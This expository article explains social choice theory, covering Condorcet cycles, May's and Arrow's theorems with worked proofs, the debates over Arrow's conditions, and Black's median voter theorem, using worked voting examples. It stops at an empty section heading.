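# Arrow's theorem, the median voter theorem and the choice of mean, median or another summary of people's preferences

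## What does it mean to turn many preferences into one collective signal?

Social choice theory studies methods for combining the preferences, votes or judgments of several people into one collective result, such as an election winner, a committee's budget or a restaurant's rating. Each result represents many people who did not agree, and somebody chose the method that produced it, often without realizing there were other options. The Marquis de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda pioneered the field in eighteenth-century France, where they disagreed about how to run an election, and Kenneth Arrow, Duncan Black and Amartya Sen made it mathematical in the twentieth century.

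Suppose five members of a club have to set a budget on a scale from 0 to 100. They want 10, 20, 25, 30 and 90. The *mean* is the sum of the figures divided by the number of people, here 175 divided by 5, or 35. The *median* is the middle figure when they are put in order, here 25. (An even number of people leaves two middle figures, and any value from one to the other counts as a median.) Both numbers summarise the same five preferences, but they differ by ten points because the last member's figure is so far from the others. If she had asked for 40 instead of 90, the mean would also have been 25, and the median would not have changed.

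According to Karl Pearson's *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*, the statistician Francis Galton considered in 1907 how a group should settle on one figure when its members prefer different ones, under the title "One Vote, One Value". Galton's examples were a jury assessing damages and a council or committee fixing a sum of money for some purpose, and he thought the average was misleading in both.

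### Profiles and rules

A group chooses among *options*, such as candidates, policies or budgets. A *profile* is the list of everyone's preferences, one entry per person, so the club's profile is (10, 20, 25, 30, 90). An *aggregation rule* is a function that takes any admissible profile and returns a group result. Admissible profiles are the ones the rule covers, which may be only some of them. For example, a rule for budgets between 0 and 100 gives no result if one club member writes "as little as possible".

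In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, an aggregation rule is only a mapping from inputs to outputs. Two committees that follow different procedures therefore use the same rule if they reach the same result for every combination of members' preferences.

This definition allows many rules. Three people voting yes or no can produce eight profiles, and if each profile may lead to yes, no or a tie, there are 3⁸, or 6,561, possible rules. One of them copies the second person's vote, and another picks whichever side got fewer votes. To choose a rule for a reason, we therefore have to name some properties that a good rule should have. Arrow listed a few such properties and asked which rules have them all. His impossibility theorem shows that, for rankings of three or more options, no rule does.

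### Rankings, ratings and ideal points

People can express a preference in several forms, and the form limits what any rule can do with it. A *ranking* puts the options in order from best to worst. It carries only *ordinal* information, which shows that someone prefers A to B but not how strongly. A *rating* gives each option its own value on a fixed scale, so two options can share a value and a voter can mark all of them low. If the numbers are meant as amounts, ratings also carry *cardinal* information, which includes the size of the differences. Verbal grades such as poor, acceptable and good fall in between, since they have an order but no stated distances. A person may also name just an *ideal point*, the position on a scale that she likes best, as the club members did.

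A rating can always be boiled down to a ranking, but nobody can recover the rating afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* has a small example in which five voters grade three candidates from 0 to 4:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Voter 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Voter 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Voter 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Voter 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Mean | 2.6 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
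| Median | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Voters 1 and 2 have the same ranking, A then B then C, although voter 2 thinks somewhat better of C. A rule that reads only rankings cannot tell these two people apart. The example also shows how much can hang on the method of counting. A has the highest mean grade and B the highest median grade. C has neither, yet three of the five voters grade C above A, and three of the five grade C above B. (Taking a mean of grades also assumes that a 4 from one voter is worth as much as a 4 from another, which is a substantial assumption about people.)

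An ideal point also leaves out how a person ranks the other options. The club member who wants 25 has not revealed whether she would choose 10 or 45. If she always prefers the nearer figure, she would choose 10, which is 15 away, over 45, which is 20 away. But if she would much rather overspend than run short, she might choose 45. Getting a ranking from her ideal point takes an extra assumption about the shape of her preferences.

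Rules also differ in what they return, which can be a ranking of all the options, a single winner (or a set of tied winners), a number, or a lottery, meaning a set of odds over the options. A hiring committee needs a winner, and probably a ranking as well in case the winner turns the job down. The club needs a number, which may well be one that nobody asked for, such as 35. The club can use that figure because every number between 0 and 100 is an available budget. In an election, an average of first choices would not correspond to any candidate, because no candidate is two-thirds A and one-third B.

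For options that do not lie on a scale, two ways of counting have dominated the subject since the eighteenth century. *Pairwise majority* takes two options at a time and puts first the one that more people prefer. The *Borda score* gives an option points for its place in each person's ranking: with four options, 3 points for a first place, 2 for a second, 1 for a third and none for a last. A second profile from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on voting methods, with 21 voters and four candidates, separates them:

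| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, C, D |
| 5 | A, C, B, D |
| 7 | B, D, C, A |
| 6 | C, B, D, A |

Candidate C beats A by 13 votes to 8, B by 11 to 10 and D by 14 to 7. An option that beats every other in this way is a *Condorcet winner*. But B has the highest Borda score, with 44 points to C's 38, A's 24 and D's 20. This is because the Borda score takes into account the margin of each pairwise contest as well as who won it, and B loses to C by only one vote but beats D by 21 to 0. If the 21 voters had marked only their first choice, A would have won with eight votes, although the other 13 voters put A last.

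B's 44 points equal the number of votes B collects across its three head-to-head contests: 13 against A, 10 against C and 21 against D. Those contests have 63 votes in total, so B's average share is about 70 percent. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, define the Borda score as this average share, the probability that a randomly drawn person prefers the option to a randomly drawn rival. If every rival is equally likely to be drawn, the points, vote totals and average shares all rank the candidates in the same order, so they are three ways of applying the same rule.

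Borda and Condorcet first disagreed over whether the group in an example like this "really" prefers B or C, and theorists still take both sides.

### Majorities that run in a circle

Condorcet's side of the quarrel has a difficulty that he found himself and published in 1785. His own example was complicated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) has the version that everyone now uses, with three people and three options:

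- Person 1 ranks A first, then B, then C.
- Person 2 ranks B first, then C, then A.
- Person 3 ranks C first, then A, then B.

There are three pairs to vote on.

| Contest | Votes for the first option | Votes for the second option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | Persons 1 and 3 | Person 2 | A wins, 2 to 1 |
| B against C | Persons 1 and 2 | Person 3 | B wins, 2 to 1 |
| C against A | Persons 2 and 3 | Person 1 | C wins, 2 to 1 |

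So the group prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, which is called a *Condorcet cycle*. The majority preferences are not *transitive*, even though each person's are. Preferences are transitive if anyone who prefers a first option to a second and the second to a third also prefers the first to the third. There is no Condorcet winner, because whichever option the group chooses, two of its three members prefer the same alternative to it.

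A chairman who knows the rankings can exploit this by choosing the order of the votes. If the group votes on A against B and then pits the winner against C, C wins. Starting with B against C makes A the winner, and starting with C against A makes B the winner, even though nobody's preferences have changed. The Borda score avoids the circle, but on this profile it produces a three-way tie, since every option has one first place, one second and one last.

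If every possible profile were equally likely, cycles would become more common as the numbers of people and options grew, and a large electorate would probably have one. Real preferences are not spread that evenly, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on social choice reports that even small systematic departures from evenness can make cycles much rarer. Black proved that majorities in the club cannot cycle if each member likes a budget less the further it lies from her own figure on either side, and that the median member's figure of 25 then beats every other budget.

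### Faithful in what sense?

Calling one of these results faithful to the group can mean any of three things. The difference is easy to miss in a yes-or-no vote, the simplest case, because there is a good argument for majority rule under each meaning.

One reading is that the group has a conflict to settle, and the result is faithful if the procedure was fair. Kenneth May showed in 1952 that majority rule is the only rule for choosing between two options that meets four conditions. It accepts every combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and ensures that a voter who switches to an option never hurts it and breaks any tie in its favour. None of these conditions concerns whether the decision turns out well for anybody.

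On a second reading, a faithful result is the one that does the people concerned the most good in total. Majority rule achieves this if everyone has the same amount at stake, because it leaves the fewest people disappointed. It can fail when the stakes are unequal. Three people who would each gain 1 unit from one option can outvote two who would each gain 2 from the other, so the group gets 3 units instead of 4. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey showed in 2010 that the best rule for total welfare in such cases weights each vote by what the voter stands to gain or lose, which violates May's demand to treat all voters alike.

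The remaining interpretation treats votes as evidence. A jury wants to know whether the defendant did it, and its verdict is faithful if it is correct. By Condorcet's jury theorem, if three jurors each judge correctly 60 percent of the time, independently of one another, a majority of them will be right 64.8 percent of the time. This figure approaches 100 percent as the jury grows, but if each juror is right less than half the time, it approaches zero instead. If all the jurors take their opinion from the same person, their majority is only about as accurate as a single juror.

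The five budget figures could belong to any of these situations. If the members are dividing money that all of them paid in, nobody is mistaken and they need a settlement. If the money will buy something that matters far more to some members than to others, the size of each member's gain is also relevant. If 10, 20, 25, 30 and 90 are guesses at the cost of a roof repair, there is a right answer, and the member who said 90 is either badly wrong or the only one who has inspected the roof. Halpern and colleagues similarly distinguish people who make noisy observations of one common truth from people whose values differ. Different aggregates serve these different purposes, and the five numbers alone don't show which purpose the club has.

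Galton used the middlemost figure in a letter about juries and committees, and within a week he used it again in *Vox Populi* (Galton, 1907) to summarize guesses of an ox's dressed weight from a competition at a cattle show. The middlemost guess was 1,207 pounds, which could be checked against the true weight of 1,198 pounds, whereas a committee's budget has no true value to check against.

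## Can any rule turn every set of rankings into one faithful group ranking?

When there are only two options, majority rule gives a faithful group ranking. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that it is the only rule that meets his four conditions. The proof is short if the votes are written as numbers, as in Hansen (2009), *Kenneth O. May*. Let person i's vote Dᵢ be 1 if she prefers x, −1 if she prefers y and 0 if she is indifferent. A rule turns the list (D₁, …, Dₙ) into a group result D, also 1, 0 or −1.

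May's rule must treat all voters alike, so D can depend only on the number of votes of each kind. Suppose there are as many 1s as −1s. Swapping x and y turns every 1 into a −1 and every −1 into a 1, so the counts stay the same and so does D. But the rule must also treat both options alike, so the swap must reverse D. Only 0 is its own opposite, so the result must be a tie. If an indifferent voter then switches to x, the tie must break in x's favour, and further votes for x cannot undo that. Adding votes to a tie in this way produces every possible majority for x, and the same argument applies to y, so only majority rule meets May's conditions.

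Maskin (2024) points out in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* that the Borda count, runoffs and plurality rule (the option with the most first choices wins) all amount to majority rule when there are two options. With three options, these rules can pick different winners, and people can disagree about which rule to use.

### Arrow's five conditions

Arrow worked out the general case while he was still a graduate student. He published the result in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* in 1950, expanded it into the book *Social Choice and Individual Values* in 1951, and restated the conditions in the book's second edition in 1963.

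Let X be the set of options and let n people each have a *weak ordering* of X, meaning a transitive ranking that compares every pair and may contain ties. Write x Rᵢ y if person i likes x at least as much as y, and x Pᵢ y if she strictly prefers x to y. The rule f takes the profile (R₁, …, Rₙ) and returns a group relation R, whose strict part is P. A star marks the corresponding relations in a second profile.

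| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | f returns a result for every list (R₁, …, Rₙ) of weak orderings of X | The rule copes with any combination of individual rankings |
| Social ordering | R = f(R₁, …, Rₙ) is always a weak ordering of X | The result is a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle |
| Weak Pareto, or unanimity | If x Pᵢ y for every i, then x P y | If everyone strictly prefers x to y, so does the group |
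| Non-dictatorship | There is no person d such that x P_d y implies x P y for all x and y in every profile | Nobody's strict preferences always prevail |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | If every Rᵢ orders x and y exactly as Rᵢ* does, then R orders x and y exactly as R* does | The group's order of two options depends only on how individuals order those two |

Arrow's theorem is that no rule meets all five conditions when there are at least three options and a finite number of people. If ties are allowed, each person can rank three options in 13 ways, so three people have 2,197 possible profiles, or combinations of rankings. There are 13 to the power 2,197 possible rules for assigning a group ranking to every profile, a number with 2,448 digits, and each of these rules breaks at least one of the other conditions.

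In the 1950 version, Arrow required that an option never fall in the group ranking because somebody came to like it more, and that no group preference be fixed regardless of what people want. He derived unanimity from these two conditions and independence, rather than assuming it. He also called his conditions value judgments, so they are open to dispute in a way that the axioms of arithmetic are not.

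No condition on the list is redundant, because for each one there is a rule that breaks it and meets the other four:

| Rule | Unrestricted domain | Social ordering | Weak Pareto | Non-dictatorship | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise majority | Meets | Breaks | Meets | Meets | Meets |
| Borda | Meets | Meets | Meets | Meets | Breaks |
| Dictatorship (copy one person's ranking) | Meets | Meets | Meets | Breaks | Meets |
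| Alphabetical order, whatever people prefer | Meets | Meets | Breaks | Meets | Meets |

Pairwise majority rule violates the social ordering condition because it can produce Condorcet's cycle. If the sets of rankings that produce cycles were excluded from the start, it would violate only the unrestricted domain condition.

The Borda count violates independence, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. Three voters rank four options ABCD, BACD and BACD, and the four places earn 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. B gets 3 + 4 + 4 = 11 points and A gets 4 + 3 + 3 = 10, so B ranks above A. Now voter 1 moves B from second place to last, giving ACDB. B drops to 1 + 4 + 4 = 9 points and A keeps its 10, so A ranks above B. Voter 1 still prefers A to B and the other two still prefer B to A, so under independence the group's order of A and B should not have changed.

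### Why the conditions clash

Two people are enough to show the difficulty, and Arrow used two in his 1950 proof. Suppose neither person ever prevails over the other, so the group is indifferent between any two options they disagree about. Person 1 ranks A, B, C and person 2 ranks C, A, B. Both prefer A to B, so the group does too. They disagree about B and C, and about A and C, so the group is indifferent between the options in each of those pairs. But if the group prefers A to B and is indifferent between B and C, it has to prefer A to C. A rule that treats every disagreement as a tie therefore fails to produce a ranking, so one person must prevail over the other on at least one pair.

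The general proof shows that this kind of power cannot stay confined to one pair of options. The version below is from Amartya Sen's *Collective Choice and Social Welfare*, as reproduced in Goldman's *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (1998). It starts with a rule that meets every condition except perhaps non-dictatorship and identifies coalitions that always get their way. A coalition is *decisive* for A over B if the group ranks A above B whenever all the coalition's members do, whatever anyone else prefers. It is *almost decisive* for A over B if the group ranks A above B whenever all the coalition's members do and everyone outside it has the opposite preference. This is a weaker property because it guarantees nothing when some outsiders agree with the coalition or are indifferent.

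Suppose, then, that a coalition G is almost decisive for A over B, and let C be any other option. Unrestricted domain means that the rule has to return a result for this profile:

| People | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Members of G | A, then B, then C |
| Everyone else | B above both A and C, with A and C in any order |

Members of G prefer A to B and everyone else prefers B to A, so the group ranks A above B. Everyone prefers B to C, so by weak Pareto the group ranks B above C. By social ordering, the group's ranking is transitive, so the group also ranks A above C. This holds however the people outside G order A and C. By independence, the position of B doesn't affect how the group ranks A against C, so the group ranks A above C in every profile where the members of G do. G is therefore decisive for A over C.

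The same reasoning works when C replaces A, the first option in the pair. Suppose the members of G rank C, then A, then B, and everyone else ranks both C and B above A. Weak Pareto puts C above A, and G's decisiveness puts A above B, so the group ranking puts C above B. This holds however everyone else ranks C against B, so G is decisive for C over B.

A coalition with power over one pair can therefore swap either option for a third and keep its power. Power to rank A over B gives it power to rank A over C, then B over C, and then B over A. Repeating the swaps extends this power to every pair, including A over B itself. This completes the first half of the proof, which shows that a coalition that is almost decisive for one pair is decisive for all of them. The argument needs a third option to swap in, so it doesn't apply when there are only two.

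The other half shrinks the coalition. Let G be decisive and have at least two members, and split it into two parts, G₁ and G₂, with at least one person in each. Starr and Moon (2010), in their lecture notes, use this profile:

| People | Ranking |
|---|---|
| G₁ | A, B, C |
| G₂ | B, C, A |
| Everyone else | C, A, B |

This is Condorcet's cycle with coalitions in place of the three people. All of G prefers B to C, so the group ranks B above C. If the group also ranks A above C, it sides with G₁ against everyone else, because only G₁ prefers A to C. By independence, the group ranks A above C in every profile with the same preferences between A and C, so G₁ is almost decisive for that pair and, by the first half of the proof, decisive for all pairs. If the group does not rank A above C, it ranks C at least as high as A, and since B is above C, B must be above A. Only G₂ prefers B to A, so by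 the same argument G₂ is decisive for all pairs.

Either way, a decisive coalition of two or more contains a smaller decisive coalition. By weak Pareto, all the people together form a decisive coalition, so the shrinking can begin there. Someone who splits an electorate of a million as evenly as possible each time needs no more than 20 rounds to reach a coalition of one. That person is a dictator, which non-dictatorship forbids. (With infinitely many people the splitting might never end, so the theorem covers only finite groups.)

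*Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (2025) restates the result in reverse, showing that if a rule meets the other four conditions, some profile must make the group's preferences intransitive. Condorcet had found this fault in majority voting, and Arrow showed that any voting method that avoids it must break one of the other conditions.

### Choosing a condition to give up

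Anyone who wants to combine rankings has to drop or weaken at least one of Arrow's conditions. Weak Pareto is an unlikely choice, because a rule that overrode unanimous preferences would be a strange way to summarize them. Arrow thought the condition "not debatable except perhaps on a philosophy of systematically denying people whatever they want". But Sen showed in 1970 that weak Pareto and unrestricted domain together can conflict with giving each person the last word on some private matters.

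Non-dictatorship has attracted even less argument, though its definition can count someone who only follows others as a dictator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Zelig, the human chameleon of Woody Allen's film, who sits on a committee of three and takes on the preferences of whoever is sitting closest. The committee decides by majority and Zelig always has one ally, so the committee prefers whatever he strictly prefers. This makes him a dictator in Arrow's sense. Unrestricted domain removes the oddity, since the rule must then also handle sets of rankings in which Zelig disagrees with both colleagues.

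Arrow assumed unrestricted domain because people often choose a rule before they know what anyone will want from it. If they know something about those preferences, the rule doesn't have to handle every set of rankings. For example, a rule for dividing a pie among selfish people never has to deal with someone who wants a smaller slice. But such knowledge doesn't always avoid the impossibility. Arrow considered two selfish people sharing ten units each of two goods, where the first person might get 5 and 1, 4 and 2, or 3 and 3. None of these divisions gives either person more of both goods than another does, so each person could rank the three in any order, and Arrow's impossibility result still applies. The restriction Black used for budgets like the club's is more useful, because it keeps majorities from cycling when the number of voters is odd.

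Independence is the most disputed condition. Arrow first defended it with the case of a candidate who dies after the votes are in. He thought the officials should surely cross out the dead candidate's name and count the rest as though he had never stood. Arrow showed that the Borda count fails this test with an example of four candidates and three voters. Two voters rank the candidates x, y, z, w, and the third ranks them z, w, x, y. With 4 points for first place down to 1 for last, x beats z by 10 to 8. If y drops out and first place is worth 3 points instead, x and z tie on 7, even though every voter ranked y below x.

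The example is persuasive, but it does not quite fit the condition. Independence compares two profiles with the same options but different preferences, whereas a death removes an option and leaves everyone's preferences unchanged. Hansson argued in 1973 that Arrow had confused two different requirements, and Bordes and Tideman defended Arrow in 1991.

In 1963 Arrow added the argument for independence that one could in principle observe people's preferences among the available options, but not among options that society cannot have. The political scientist Gerry Mackie replied in 2003 that this argument relies on two different senses of "irrelevant". In the US presidential election of 2000, George W. Bush, Al Gore and Ralph Nader were on the ballot. Whether the voters as a group preferred Gore to Bush should not depend on what they thought of Abraham Lincoln, who was not running. But independence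 also excludes what they thought of Nader, who was running and whose support anyone could observe as easily as Gore's.

Mackie's objection seems right insofar as the dead candidate and the argument from observation give reasons to ignore only options that nobody can choose. Arrow's condition also requires ignoring options that people can choose, and he needs another reason for that.

Spoilers come closest to justifying the independence condition. Maskin imagines a Republican primary in which 40 percent of voters have one ranking (Trump, Kasich, Rubio), 25 percent have a second (Rubio, Kasich, Trump), and 35 percent have a third (Kasich, Trump, Rubio). Under plurality rule Trump wins with 40 percent, although 60 percent prefer Kasich to him, because Rubio takes first-place votes that would otherwise go to Kasich. If the Rubio supporters instead ranked Kasich first, Trump second and Rubio third,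 Kasich would be the first choice of 60 percent, and almost any rule would put him above Trump. No voter would have changed their order of Kasich and Trump, so a rule that satisfies independence would have to put Kasich above Trump in the original contest too.

Maskin nevertheless thinks that independence is stronger than necessary for this purpose and discards evidence about how much people care. Suppose 45 of 100 voters rank x, z, y and the other 55 rank y, x, z. If each voter gives 3 points to their first choice, 2 to their second and 1 to their third, x gets 245 points and y gets 210. If the 45 voters change their ranking to x, y, z, x still has 245 points but y now leads with 255. Independence rules out this reversal. Maskin thinks the reversal makes sense, because a voter who places z between x and y probably sees a wider gap between them than a voter who places z below both.

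Suppose three options, x, y and z, are worth 9, 6 and 1 to a voter, but an outsider doesn't know which is which. If z is in the middle, x and y differ by 8. If z is at the bottom, they differ by 3, and if z is at the top, they differ by 5. So as long as the outsider has no reason to treat the three options differently, ranking z between x and y indicates, on average, a stronger preference between them.

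Maskin's modified condition requires the group's order of x and y to stay the same only if every voter keeps the same order of x and y and also the same number of options between them. Plurality rule and runoffs both fail it because of spoilers. Borda passes. Maskin proves that Borda is in fact the only continuous rule that passes and that also accepts every profile, treats voters and options alike, responds to a changed vote, and satisfies a mild consistency condition. (If separate populations all arrive at the same strict ranking, the option at the top of it must also come top when they vote together.)

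This is a strong case for Borda, but in the earlier example with 21 voters, the winner depends on whether D runs. B wins if D is on the ballot, but if D withdraws, C beats B by 24 points to 23, even though all 21 voters rank D below B. D makes the difference because seven voters rank it between B and C, and all seven prefer B. On Maskin's view, their rankings are evidence that they care a good deal about getting B instead of C. But they may have thought D only slightly better than C, and their ballots would count the same either way. Someone who could add a few more options like D to the ballot could also decide the election.

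Other ways of weakening independence keep different parts of it. Ariel Rubinstein proposed in 1980 that the group's order of A and B should not depend on how voters rank another option C against another option D. *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method* (2025) calls this the independence of irrelevant defeats. The Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many pairwise majority contests they win, satisfies it. So does Borda, because an option's points come entirely from its own contests. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) also finds that aggregation becomes possible with only minor modifications to Arrow's axioms. People who find full independence implausible can therefore choose from several weaker conditions, but they still face the old dispute between Borda and Condorcet.

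### Does a group need a ranking?

The economist James Buchanan objected in 1954 to a different condition, social ordering. Arrow had defended it by saying that the group's result should reflect rational choice. Buchanan replied that this attributes to a group a property that belongs to individuals. A person with cyclical preferences may be confused, but when majority votes among three people cycle, each of them can still know exactly what she wants.

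In 1963 Arrow changed his defence of transitivity, arguing that it matters because it makes the group's choice independent of the path taken to it. Without transitivity, the chairman in Condorcet's example could pick the winner. This is a better reason because it doesn't rely on any claim about group minds and concerns a practical defect that any committee member might complain about.

Path independence also justifies less than Arrow demanded. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Charles Plott showed in 1973 that the choice can be independent of the path even if group indifference is not transitive, provided that strict group preference is. One rule that fits this weaker requirement ranks x above y only when everybody strictly prefers x, and otherwise declares a tie. For the 21 voters, it ranks B above D, since they all agree on that, and ties A with both. The rule meets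 all of Arrow's other conditions, but it is impractical for making decisions because one dissenter in a million can turn a preference into a tie.

Allan Gibbard found that this unattractive feature is unavoidable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, he wrote the proof as a student, in a term paper for a seminar that Arrow, Sen and John Rawls taught at Harvard in 1968 and 1969. Gibbard (2014) published it in *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma*. If a rule meets Arrow's other conditions and allows only indifference to be intransitive, there must be a set of people called oligarchs. When all the oligarchs strictly prefer x to y, so does the group, and when even one of them strictly prefers y to x, the group cannot rank x above y. Gibbard called this a *liberum veto* oligarchy, after the old Polish parliament, where a single member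 could block a decision. A dictatorship is an oligarchy with one member, and the rule that requires unanimity is an oligarchy that includes everyone.

A more radical response is to give up having one group ranking for all occasions. Gibbard (2014), in *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions*, traces the impossibility mainly to combining independence with what he calls fixity, the requirement that a single group preference relation settle every choice, whatever options are available. He argues that Arrow's own case for independence undermines the case for fixity. For example, if officials run a fresh Borda count on whichever options are available, they choose B when D is on the ballot and C when it isn't. Both counts use only preferences among the available options, as the argument about the dead candidate requires. The group then has no single order of B and C that holds in both situations,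 but this may not matter if it only ever needs to fill one post.

### Is there a will of the people?

In 1982 the political scientist William Riker went much further, arguing that Arrow's theorem shows democracy to be an incoherent illusion if it means government by the will of the people. The example of the 21 voters gives this reading some support, because their rankings produced a different winner under each of three rules. Whoever picked the rule therefore helped determine what the people were said to have chosen.

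Riker's critics have two good replies. Buchanan's is that if a group has no will of its own, its lack of a coherent preference is no special failure of democracy. The other, from critics of independence, is that Arrow's conditions are a poor test of coherence. *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method* observes that no ranked voting method in practical use satisfies independence, and concludes that the plausible lesson of the theorem is that the condition is too strong. A rule that takes account of Nader voters when it compares Gore with Bush may be using relevant information, which does not make it incoherent.

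Riker's reading also goes further than the theorem. Arrow proved that no rule works for every profile, but a given electorate may still have given a coherent answer, and Arrow himself wrote that the voting paradox "need not occur". For the 21 voters, pairwise majorities produce a consistent ranking of C, then B, then D, then A. Someone who trusts majorities can say what this group prefers, and so can someone who trusts Borda, though their answers differ and they still have to argue about which is better. Riker's case is stronger where majorities do cycle, since any choice then goes against the wishes of some majority. How often that happens depends on the actual voters, not on the theorem.

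The theorem also doesn't measure how badly a rule fails, since a rule breaks a condition if it does so on even one profile. *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms* (2025) proposes a finer measure for independence. To compute it, one removes each candidate in turn, applies the rule again, and counts how many pairs of the remaining candidates have changed places. Dividing the total by its largest possible value and subtracting the result from 1 gives a score between 0 and 1. A score of 1 means that no removal changes the order of the others, and a score of 0 means that every removal reverses it completely.

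For the 21 voters there are four candidates to remove and three pairs left each time, so at most 12 changes are possible. The three rules come out like this:

| Rule | Full ranking | Pairs that change places | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise majority | C, B, D, A | 0 | 1.00 |
| Borda | B, C, A, D | 2 | 0.83 |
| Plurality | A, B, C, D | 3 | 0.75 |

Under Borda, removing D puts C above B, and removing B puts D above A. Under plurality rule, removing any one of A, B or C causes one reversal. Removing C makes A lose the election, because C's six supporters all move to B. Both rules violate independence, so a yes-or-no test would not distinguish them. Borda does somewhat better on this profile, but a different electorate could give a different order. Pairwise majority can't be scored on Condorcet's profile because it produces no ranking there.

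## When does majority rule settle on the median person's choice?

Unlike on Condorcet's profile, pairwise majority produces a ranking on profiles like the club's, where the options lie on a line and each person likes an option less the further it is from her ideal point in either direction. The Scottish economist Duncan Black published his theorem about such preferences in 1948.

Such preferences are *single-peaked*, because a graph of how much the person likes each option rises to one peak and then falls. More exactly, if two options lie on the same side of her ideal point, she prefers the nearer one. The club member who wants 25 must prefer 30 to 40, but she can rank 40 above or below 20. Another member might think the club should either do things properly or not bother, and so rank 90 first, 0 second and 45 last. Her preferences are not single-peaked, because she ranks 45 last even though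 it lies between the other two options. Black expected to find single-peaked preferences in "some important practical problems", and Vlek's *Duncan Black* (2009) gives the legal school-leaving age as an example.

Black's theorem assumes an odd number of voters whose preferences are all single-peaked on the same line. Under these assumptions, the median ideal point beats every other option in a pairwise majority vote, so it is the Condorcet winner. The majority preferences over all the options are also transitive.

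### Why the median wins

Let n be the number of voters and m the median ideal point, and take any option y to the left of m. The median voter and everyone to her right are (n + 1)/2 people, a majority. For each of these voters, m either is her ideal point or lies between y and her ideal point, so she prefers m to y. The same argument, with left and right swapped, applies to any option to the right of m.

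The club can check this with a vote between its median, 25, and its mean, 35. If each member votes for the figure closer to their own, the members who want 10, 20 and 25 vote for 25. The member who wants 90 votes for 35, and the member who wants 30 is indifferent because both figures are 5 away from hers. So 25 wins three votes to one.

The second part of the theorem follows from the first. Suppose the number of voters is odd and nobody is indifferent between any two options. No contest can then end in a tie, so if majority preferences were intransitive, some three options would form a cycle. Everyone's preferences over those three options alone are still single-peaked on the line, so by the first part one of the three beats the other two. But in a cycle every option loses to one of the others, so there can be no cycle and majority preferences must be transitive.

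Miller (2014), in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*, proves transitivity in a way that also covers people who are indifferent between an option on the left and one on the right. He shows that if y beats z, then any option that beats y also beats z.

Miller also shows that if everyone judges by distance, the majority's ranking is the same as the median voter's. In the club, whichever of two budgets lies closer to 25 wins, so 35 beats 10 by three votes to two. Moving the other members' ideal points would not change these results as long as the median stayed at 25.

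This stronger result can fail when preferences are single-peaked but lopsided. Suppose the median member, who wants 25, would rather overspend than underspend and ranks 40 above 20, while the member who wants 30 hates overspending and ranks 20 above 40. Then 20 beats 40 by three votes to two, even though the median member prefers 40. Her ideal point still beats every other option, but the majority no longer always agrees with her when the vote is between two other options.

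### How this fits with Arrow's theorem

Black's result is consistent with Arrow's because it gives up unrestricted domain by assuming single-peaked preferences. Without that restriction, pairwise majority voting violates only Arrow's social ordering condition, and with it, voting satisfies that condition when the number of voters is odd. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, majority voting still satisfies non-dictatorship, provided that the domain is varied enough that no one is the median voter in every profile.

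Condorcet's profile lies outside this domain however one arranges the options on a line. A person with single-peaked preferences never ranks the middle of three options last, because it is nearer to her ideal point than one of the ends is. In Condorcet's example, person 1 ranks C last, person 2 ranks A last and person 3 ranks B last, so whichever option is in the middle, somebody ranks it last.

An even number of voters causes a different problem, because votes can tie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of two people with the rankings C, A, B and B, C, A, which are both single-peaked on the line B, C, A. Their votes tie on A against B and on B against C. If a tie means that two options are equally good for the group, then A should be as good as C, but both people prefer C to A.

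The repair is to add one extra voter with a fixed ranking that is single-peaked on the same line. The total is then odd and Black's theorem applies. If the extra ranking is B, C, A, the group's ranking is B, C, A as well. If it is A, C, B, the group ranks C first, then A, then B, because the two real people can still outvote the extra one when they agree. The extra ranking has to stay the same whatever the real people want, since otherwise the group's order of A and B could change with somebody's opinion of C, and the rule would violate independence. (Hervé Moulin later built a whole family of rules out of such phantom votes.)

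If a sixth member joined the club and wanted a budget of 28, the two middle ideal points would be 25 and 28. No budget from 25 to 28 would lose to any other, but none would beat all the others, so somebody would have to choose one. In practice, a committee may give its chairman a casting vote to break ties.

### Putting the people in order

Single-peakedness is sufficient for a Condorcet winner but not necessary. Another sufficient condition is that preferences are *single-crossing*, which means that people can be lined up, by income, say, or from left-wing to right-wing, so that for every two options, everyone who prefers one stands on one side of everyone who prefers the other. If the number of people is odd and no one is indifferent, the person in the middle of the line is in the majority in every contest. The majority therefore ranks the options as she does, and her favourite wins.

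Saporiti and Tohmé, in *Single-Crossing, Strategic Voting and the Median Choice Rule*, give an example with three people and the options x, y and z:

| Person | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| Left | x, y, z |
| Middle | x, z, y |
| Right | z, y, x |

Only the right-hand person prefers y or z to x, and only the left-hand person prefers y to z, so the profile is single-crossing. The group ranks x first, then z, then y, exactly as the middle person does. But each option is somebody's last choice, so this profile, like Condorcet's, is not single-peaked on any line. Saporiti and Tohmé also give an example of a profile that is single-peaked but not single-crossing, so neither condition implies the other.

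Single-crossing is often a more natural assumption in economics than single-peakedness. For example, it may be easier to assume that support for lower taxes rises with income than that each person's preferences over tax rates have a single peak.

### Can discussion put the options on a line?

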